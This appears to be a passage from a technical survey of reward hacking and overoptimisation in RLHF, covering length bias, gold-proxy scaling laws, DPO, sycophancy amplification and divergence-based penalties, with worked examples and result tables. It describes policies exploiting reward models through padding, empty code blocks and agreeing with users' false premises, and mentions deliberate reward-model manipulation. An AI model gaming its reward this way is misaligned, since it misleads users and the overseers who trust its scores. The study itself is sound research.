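A policy that exploits a preference for length is harder to notice than one that repeats backticks, because its answers look normal. Researchers had often dismissed the growth in answer length during RLHF as a side effect of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the improvement in reward this growth explained.

The experiments used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three datasets. WebGPT contains questions with long answers, labelled by human annotators. The Stack Exchange data followed Hugging Face's set-up and contains 100,000 pairs of technical answers, labelled by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them under instructions to be unhelpful.

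| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
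| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other changes by sorting the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward in each bin before and after PPO. The averages would have risen if the policy had learned to write better answers of the same length. If it had only learned to write longer ones, answers would have moved into the higher-scoring bins without changing the average in each bin.

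Singhal and colleagues attribute 70–90% of the gain in reward on WebGPT and RLCD to longer answers. Their figures for WebGPT under ordinary PPO imply 98%, but that estimate is less certain because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, which left few length bins to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and length still explained about 85% of the gain.

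On Stack Exchange the share was about 47%. This is not good evidence that votes make a cleaner signal than paid comparisons, because the policy's answers were already close to the maximum length before PPO began, so it had little room to gain reward by writing more. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may give a reward model more features to use besides length.

The method also counts anything that comes with length as part of length. A longer programming answer may have an example, a warning about an edge case or a second solution, and readers may want all of these. So the team ran PPO again with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens. On Stack Exchange, an answer of 250 tokens earned the full score, and the score fell in proportion to the answer's distance from that length. Language models acting as judges in place of humans then compared the results with answers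 from the starting model.

The policy trained on the learned reward won 58% of these comparisons, and the policy trained on length alone won 59%. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won 57%. A reward based only on length did as well as a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs of real answers. Results were similar on the other two datasets. The length reward won 56% and the learned reward 58% on WebGPT, and they won 64% and 63% on RLCD.

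Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the model judges may themselves prefer long answers. On WebGPT, however, answers from the policy trained with a length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. The length reward must therefore have changed more than the length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy reached the required length by adding description. On Stack Exchange, the two methods gave answers of nearly the same length and almost the same win rate, so the judges' preference for length could explain the whole improvement there.

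The reward model for Stack Exchange learned something besides length. It matched the votes 70% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would have matched them 59.6% of the time. Still, choosing by length alone would give nearly half of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This fits Burghardt and colleagues' finding that voters favoured answers that took up a large share of the page.

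Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confident the reward models were about each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the models learned little and their confidence stayed near zero. Most of the pairs they predicted confidently were ones where the longer answer had won, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer had won. Length is easy to learn, and it can dominate what a reward model learns even when the longer answer wins only a modest majority of pairs.

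### Attempts to remove the length effect

The team first tried to solve the problem during PPO. On Stack Exchange, they tripled the weight on the KL penalty and, separately, rescaled the rewards. Each change shortened answers only from 257 tokens to about 250, and the judges preferred ordinary PPO to both. When the team penalized length in the reward or skipped updates on long answers, the reward on Stack Exchange did not rise.

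Changing the preference data worked better. In one experiment, pairs were removed until longer answers won about as often as shorter ones. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs agreed with votes only 61.9% of the time, down from 70%, and its scores no longer rose with length. But the policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Held-out votes have the same tilt towards long answers as the training votes, so relying on length raises a reward model's measured accuracy. Accuracy on held-out votes is therefore a poor way to choose a reward model for training a policy.

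Another change added pairs that ranked the losing answer to a question above an answer to a different question. This raised accuracy to 72.6% and cut the correlation with length from 0.55 to 0.37. The resulting policy beat ordinary PPO 58% of the time, although its answers were no shorter. These results support the finding of *Axiomatic Preference Modeling* that upvote data needs examples of irrelevant answers.

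Neither change worked everywhere. Balancing the lengths in WebGPT left the reward model little better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly changed. Since then, researchers have tried to correct the reward model itself. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reviews several of these methods. One of them, ODIN, splits the reward into a part for quality and a part for length, and drops the length part before optimisation. Another approach averages several reward models, which reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models often share errors, especially if they all learned from the same votes.

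The bias has persisted in newer reward models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several corrected reward models on a common benchmark. Its own method gave the lowest correlation between score and length, still 0.468. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Singhal and colleagues, who measured the correlation among answers to the same question. Policies trained with the corrected reward kept their performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

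Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can create a bias toward short ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect answers of different lengths and found a significant length-related bias in every one. An older model preferred long answers. Some newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, scored short wrong answers above correct ones. Such a model might score a bare `list(set(items))` above a careful explanation of the right method. The paper's own correction greatly reduced both biases in a controlled setting without lowering accuracy.

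The strength of a length correction is hard to set because some of the relationship between length and score may be deserved. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) studied this in a scoring model for mathematics. In its training data, long responses were less often correct, so part of the drop in score with length reflected real errors, and only the rest was bias. When the researchers varied how much of the bias they removed, the policy's responses grew or shrank depending on the length preference that remained. A small remaining bias does little harm when someone only reads the scores, but under optimisation it can become the easiest way to gain reward, since a policy can change its length more easily than its correctness.

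Removing one bias may also push the policy towards another, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes as redirected optimisation pressure. Length corrections leave other exploits untouched, such as the backticks in StackLLaMA. Developers could balance the data so that answers with code blocks won no more often than answers without them, but for programming questions this would remove a preference that is usually right. Adding pairs in which real code beats empty code markers would be better, but someone would have to know about the exploit in advance. The developers at Hugging Face discovered it by reading the policy's output.

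## How answer quality changes as optimisation proceeds

Optimising a flawed score can raise answer quality less than it raises the score, or raise quality for a while and then lower it. The outcome depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes, as a small example with best-of-n shows.

### Selecting with a noisy score

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The system draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score had no error, that answer's expected quality would be about 2.5. With the error, its expected quality is about 1.8, although its score averages about 3.5.

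The highest-scoring answer wins partly because it is good and partly because the error favours it. Quality and error vary equally here, so on average each accounts for half of any score. Gao and colleagues prove the general rule for normal errors. When quality and error both average zero, an answer's expected quality is its score times the ratio of the variance of quality to the combined variance of quality and error. This ratio is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Harder selection therefore widens the gap between score and expected quality but never lowers expected quality.

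Quality falls only if the very highest scores go mostly to bad answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that the reward model badly overrates, like the strings of backticks in StackLLaMA. These answers have a quality of −2 and a score of 10, and the rest are as before.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Quality, perfect score | Quality, independent errors | Quality, with the rare flaw |
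|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | −2.0 |

A batch of ten answers rarely contains one with the flaw, but a batch of 1,000 does 63% of the time, and the flawed answer is then always selected. Checking the reward model on ordinary answers would barely reveal the flaw, which lowers the correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.67. Errors that are independent of quality can also undo the gains if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are too common.

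### The distance that best-of-n moves

The KL column uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. This is the average logarithm, over the winning answers, of the factor by which keeping the best of n multiplies an answer's probability. That factor is n × u^(n−1), where u is the share of all possible answers that score no higher than the given one.

The derivation assumes that the policy almost never writes the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make this model choose the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

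The formula is accurate for long answers, where any particular text is very improbable. For short programming answers it can be much too high. If the starting model writes exactly `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` 30% of the time and this answer scores highest, the true divergence levels off at about 1.2 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 for n = 100.

### The founding experiment

Measuring the rise and fall of quality precisely takes a huge number of judgements, which would be very expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a fixed, stronger "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers, marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and held back 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest,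 and optimised policies against each proxy while recording the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team fitted a curve for each method, using d for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the starting policy's gold score to zero:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n, α is the initial rate at which quality rises with d, and β determines how soon the rise slows and reverses. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or roughly best-of-1,400, with a gain of 1.25. Halving β would double the gain at the peak and quadruple the KL divergence there.

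The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak than the best-of-n curve, returning to the starting quality at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right at very small KL divergences, because its slope is infinite at zero. Gao and colleagues tried several alternatives without this defect, but they fitted or extrapolated less well.

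The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The new results followed the predicted curve.

In the selection example with independent normal errors, expected quality divided by d stays between 0.92 and 0.95 from n = 10 to n = 10,000. The curve is nearly a straight line in d, so α is a little under 1 and β is about zero. Noise of this kind lowers α but can't produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to errors that arise as the policy moves away from the starting model and writes answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Rules that worked on the training answers then stop working. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but that stops being true at some length.

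Larger proxies were more robust. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so larger proxies helped almost entirely by making the decline later and gentler.

More data also helped, but proxies of all sizes did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 improved it substantially. α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

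A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from better answers and gained less from optimisation. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were nearly the same. The researchers had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. They tested only two sizes, both small by current standards, so these results may not hold for much more capable policies. They also warn that a policy able to manipulate its reward model deliberately could depart from these trends.

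KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence both to reach its peak and to pass it. Large changes in a policy's wording can add to the divergence without affecting quality or score. When the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

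### Training on preferences without a reward model

Developers can also train a policy directly on pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reuses the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the starting probability by e^(r/β), where β is again the penalty coefficient. Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a question. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's score. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model.

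Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods called IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people. Here too, the models' win rate rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. Models with a loose constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

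Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped relationship but don't establish its exact formula.

The cause may be different, because DPO doesn't use a reward model to score unfamiliar answers. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the preference pairs don't determine a single policy. Suppose the data for the list question contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A, and the starting model writes the two equally often. The loss is lowest when the trained model also writes them equally often. It could write each half the time, or it could write both equally rarely and nearly always give a third answer that nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, the researchers saw all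 three methods move probability to sequences outside the data.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, in which the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL budget, the most that the policy may diverge from the starting model.

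They derive this from a simplified model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A question makes a fraction p of all the answers relevant, so p measures how much the answers to different questions overlap. The result is a ceiling on the gain that holds however cleverly someone uses the comparisons:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

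The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it starts from a policy that chooses answers independently of their quality, so the quality of the chosen answer is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality in information theory limits how much any average can change when the distribution moves by K nats. In this case, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

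The data limit arises because M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers. Since qualities are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no expected gain. The optimal strategy is to pick the best compared answer that is relevant to the question, and on average at most 2pM compared answers are relevant. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), which gives the second limit after adjusting for the possibility that no compared answer is relevant.

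With full overlap (p = 1), a dataset of 3,000 comparisons has a ceiling of 4.17σ, and one of 300,000 has a ceiling of 5.16σ. Multiplying the data by 100 therefore raises the ceiling by about a quarter, and raises the largest useful KL budget from 8.7 to 13.3 nats. If only one answer in a thousand were relevant to each question, the same increase in data would raise the ceiling by about 80%, from 1.97σ to 3.58σ, because the smaller dataset would cover so few relevant answers.

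The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy answered 1,000 prompts, about a third of them on coding, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The researchers increased the number of labelled pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

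For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across datasets, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a calculated version of the optimal KL-penalised policy. Returns to data therefore diminish steeply. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because log M alone explained 99.0%. As M rises from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, and over that range √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M. For the larger proxies, however, the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

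The experiment supports the shape of the law more than the explanation behind it. None of the answers to the 128 new prompts had appeared in the comparisons, so any gain came from the proxy's ability to generalise, which the theory represents only through the overlap p. Best-of-8,192 amounts to just 8 nats. With full overlap, the data limit would exceed that from about 1,500 comparisons, and adding more should have made no difference. The gains continued up to 300,000 comparisons, which fits the theory only if the overlap is very small. The ceiling limits what the best use of the data can achieve. It flattens as K grows and never falls, so it doesn't describe what happens to a policy that is optimised too far.

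### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under a strict definition of safety, it is almost impossible to find an imperfect proxy that stays safe however much it is optimised. The paper calls a proxy and a target hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected target reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

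A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every individual answer correctly. For example, three answers to the list question might be a correct one with a clear explanation, a correct but terse one, and a wrong one.

| | Clear and correct | Terse and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy | 10 | 8 | 0 |

A policy that gives the clear answer 60% of the time and the wrong answer 40% of the time averages 6 on both the proxy and the target. A policy that always gives the terse answer averages 8 on the proxy and 5 on the target. Training that moves the policy from the first behaviour to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the target score.

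The condition is so restrictive because a policy can mix answers in any proportion, and its expected reward is a weighted average of their rewards. Every possible mixture of the three answers can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Mixtures with equal target reward lie on parallel straight lines, and so do mixtures with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, then from any point inside the triangle, some small step raises the proxy reward while lowering the target reward. This can be avoided only if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the target does or if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant proxy can't be used to train a policy.

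Skalse and colleagues prove this for sequences of decisions as well as single ones. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best by the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, because both groups still allow small changes in every direction.

With a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the target. For example, a robot may clean or skip each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards it for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that rewards it for only one is hackable, because cleaning that room alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two, even though cleaning two rooms is better. A developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model also has a finite list, but would need to know the target reward of each version to be sure that the proxy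 was unhackable.

Training on a hackable proxy won't necessarily find the harmful change. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that optimisation would be very unlikely to reach and ignores how much a reversal reduces quality. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and counts a result as hacking only if it is worse than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this standard formally and notes that it is less strict.

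With the best-of-n coefficients used above, α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality starts to fall at 6.25 nats, but the answers don't become worse than the starting model's until 25 nats. Between these two points, the policy is overoptimised but still gives better answers than the starting model.

### From gold models to human evaluators

The decline also appears when people, rather than a model, judge quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained policies against an early version of its reward model, with different strengths of KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. This experiment covered only one reward model and one task.

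In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) tried to predict the start of the curve from human ratings. They used texts that several people had rated, and gave higher-scoring texts gradually more weight, as KL-penalised training would. The gain in human-rated quality is approximately A d + B d², where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β.

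A is the product of √2, the correlation between score and quality, and the standard deviation of quality. B depends on how good the texts with extreme scores are, which cannot be determined from the correlation alone. In the selection example with independent errors, A is 1 and B is 0. Adding the rare flaw lowers A only to 0.96 but lowers B to −0.24, so the gains slow down much sooner.

Coefficients estimated from 30% of the texts predicted the gains on the other 70% better than A alone did. Choi and colleagues checked the predictions only up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, which is less than that of even best-of-2 (about 0.19 by the usual formula). They say that a negative B indicates slowing gains and does not predict a collapse. In a test with DPO training, the policy gained about half as much as in the idealised calculation at the same KL divergence. The rated texts were mainly summaries,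 translations and stories, so it is unclear how well the method would work for code.

Most evidence about stronger optimisation still comes from models that judge answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic evaluators, and that people find it hard to score an answer with a single number. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4.1 Nano as its gold evaluators.

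In these experiments, the gold model usually both labels the proxy's training data and scores the policy's final answers. A falling gold score shows that the policy has exploited a difference between the proxy and the gold model, but if both models overrate an answer for the same reason, it still gets a high gold score. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study.

One of the study's own examples shows the problem. A policy was given the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", the usual answer, which the gold model scored 0.48. Best-of-30,000 chose a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55.

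The same limitation affects how developers can check a reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. This seems much less safe to assume when the comparisons come from votes. When Singhal and colleagues removed the preference for length from their Stack Exchange data, the reward model agreed with held-out votes less often but trained a better policy, according to their model judges. In the gold-model experiment, the gold model provides both the held-out labels and the final judgement, so a proxy that matches one is more likely to do well on the other. Held-out votes can have the same bias as the training votes, even when the final evaluator doesn't.

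In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how optimisation affects one such shared bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For example, a user might write that sets keep their order and ask why the output looks wrong, and labelers might prefer a reply that accepts this premise. A reward model that reproduced these preferences perfectly would score the agreeable reply higher, so training a larger reward model on more comparisons would not solve the problem.

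Shapira and colleagues show that weak optimisation makes a behaviour more common whenever the starting model's answers with that behaviour have a higher average reward than those without it. For best-of-n, the effect depends on how often the behaviour appears among the highest-scoring answers. If the starting model agrees with a user's false premise half the time and those replies always score higher, best-of-4 returns an agreeing reply 94% of the time. The effect is much smaller when the starting model has learned the facts and rarely agrees with the user's mistake.

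Asking more people doesn't necessarily expose a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that common working conditions can push many raters' judgements in the same direction, so checks based on their agreement won't remove the error. Voters on Stack Overflow also share conditions, since they all see the same ranking. If most of them prefer a `list(set(items))` answer because of its friendly explanation, a gold model trained on their votes is likely to score it highly too. If a policy learned to give this answer every time, its gold score would rise, and the error would show up only when someone ran the code on a list like `[3, 1, 3, 2]`.

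## Keeping the policy where the score is still informative

A reward model is usually most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. Developers who keep using a flawed score can limit how far the policy moves from such answers, or correct the reward model as the policy moves.

### Setting the KL penalty

Some developers try several values of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, and then fix it. Others choose a target divergence and let the training code adjust β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this second approach as common. If the target is 10 nats, the code raises β while the policy is at 15 nats and lowers it while the policy is at 5. If every reward doubled, a fixed β would have to double too, but a target could stay the same. Developers still have to use judgement to choose the target, although the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues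 suggests raising it with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

With early stopping, which needs no penalty, developers save versions of the policy during training, judge their answers by something other than the reward model's score, and keep the version from before quality fell. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their set-up, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and not on β. The two methods can still produce different policies. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a policy partway through a run may not yet have the highest reward possible at its KL divergence from the starting policy, so they trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty strength.

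A penalty can determine whether training improves the policy or makes it worse. In an experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The starting policy's true reward was 16.37. Training on the proxy without a penalty cut it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. But the researchers picked that penalty by looking at the true reward, which developers normally can't see.

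Too strong a penalty also limits improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a policy against a small reward model after reversing a quarter of the reward model's training labels. A penalty coefficient β of 0.2 prevented the late decline in quality, but it also prevented much of the improvement.

The penalty doesn't correct the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues add that it offers less protection when the compared answers come from a source other than the starting model. This is normally the case with votes, because people wrote the answers on Stack Overflow. A reward model trained on those votes may misjudge the policy's answers even before training moves the policy away from the starting model.

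### High rewards at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues treat the score as the sum of quality and error. They proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

Suppose the starting model's average score is zero, and one answer in a billion scores 1,000 or more. A new policy gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.15 nats. If one answer in 10^15 scores 100,000 or more, giving such answers 0.01% of the time produces the same rise with a divergence of only 0.002 nats. Repeating this step further out in the tail allows a policy to reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. Nearly all its answers stay the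 same, so average quality hardly changes unless quality is also heavy-tailed.

When scores have light tails, a policy can't give extremely high-scoring answers even occasionally without moving far from the original policy. If the original policy's scores followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, giving answers that score 1,000 just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

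The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues consider the failure likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. When most of the reward comes from rare answers with extremely high scores, the policy loses less reward by letting the quality of its other answers fall than by giving those rare answers less often. Capping the score prevents unlimited reward, but it can cause errors where real value has no natural ceiling, as with a trader's profits. This seems a smaller worry for programming answers.

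Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores every answer perfectly except those within one standard deviation of average quality, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the very highest scores go to these middling answers, so selecting for higher scores can't push expected quality much above 1.

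Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token strings with both models, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The smaller model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

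Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary text. Using it in 1% of answers would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, although the search couldn't cover every sequence and the tests included only two models. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and quality depend on each other.

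### Charging more for rare answers

KL divergence is forgiving here because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence instead. In its order-2 version, the average comes before the logarithm:

D₂ = log E[π(y)/π_ref(y)], averaged over the new policy's answers

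By this measure, a policy that gives the one-in-a-billion answers 1% of the time has a divergence of 11.5 nats. A policy that gives the one-in-10^15 answers 0.01% of the time has a divergence of 16.1 nats, so moving further into the tail now increases the divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails. In their experiments, which used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and token-level attacks on the reward, the limit also kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

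*Correlated Proxies* uses the closely related chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average ratio itself minus one. With r as the correlation between score and quality on the starting policy's answers, the paper proves a lower bound for any new policy that gives only answers the starting policy could give:

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations, measured over the starting policy's answers.

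The bound follows from splitting the standardised score into r times quality plus a remainder. On the starting policy's answers, the remainder averages zero, has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any gain in score beyond that must come from quality. The resulting training objective is the expected score minus a penalty of √((1 − r²) × χ²) times the score's standard deviation, so the penalty is stronger when the score is less reliable.

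The guarantee is conservative. In the earlier selection example with independent normal errors, r is 0.71. Best-of-4 has a guaranteed gain of 0.32, but its real gain is 0.73. The guaranteed gain is zero or negative from n = 13 onwards, although quality keeps rising. But the bound would also hold for much worse-behaved errors with the same r.

In the language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty. The KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs, so this difference is weak evidence that chi-squared is better. The chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of coefficients, which is a clearer advantage.

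For tasks with many steps, the paper recommends penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A coding agent that takes hundreds of small steps could drift in a similar way.

To use the formula, developers need to know r, so they have to measure the real quality of some of the starting policy's answers. Agreement with held-out votes can't replace this measurement, because it shows how well the score predicts votes on answers written by people.

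### Pessimistic best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n falls short of an ideal policy. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough, the shortfall is at most

R × C × log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

R is the maximum reward, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting model's answers. C measures how poorly the starting model covers the ideal answers. If the ideal policy always gives one particular answer and the starting model gives it 2% of the time, C is 50. As n grows, the left-hand term shrinks and the right-hand term grows without limit. Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n gets worse at that rate.

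Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, draws n answers and gives each a weight:

weight(y) = max(0, (score(y) − c)/β)

The constant c makes the weights average one. The pessimistic rule then draws a final answer with probability proportional to its weight, which approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty with coefficient β. Suppose 999 answers score 1 and an empty code block scores 10. Best-of-1,000 always returns the code block. A KL-penalised policy with β at 1 weights each answer by e^score and returns the code block 89% of the time. The pessimistic rule, also with β at 1, returns it 1% of the time, because its linear weight makes the code block only about ten times as likely as any other answer, while the exponential weight makes it thousands of times as likely.

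Because β limits the damage, n can grow without weakening the guarantee. With the best β, the shortfall is at most proportional to ε√C, and no method can improve on that rate in general. When the reward model's error falls by a factor of 1,000, this guarantee tightens by the same factor, while the guarantee for best-of-n with the best n tightens by a factor of only about 100.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with up to 8,192 answers per question, using four reward models and Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the starting model, with best-of-n first and pessimistic selection second.

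| Reward model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH (advanced maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
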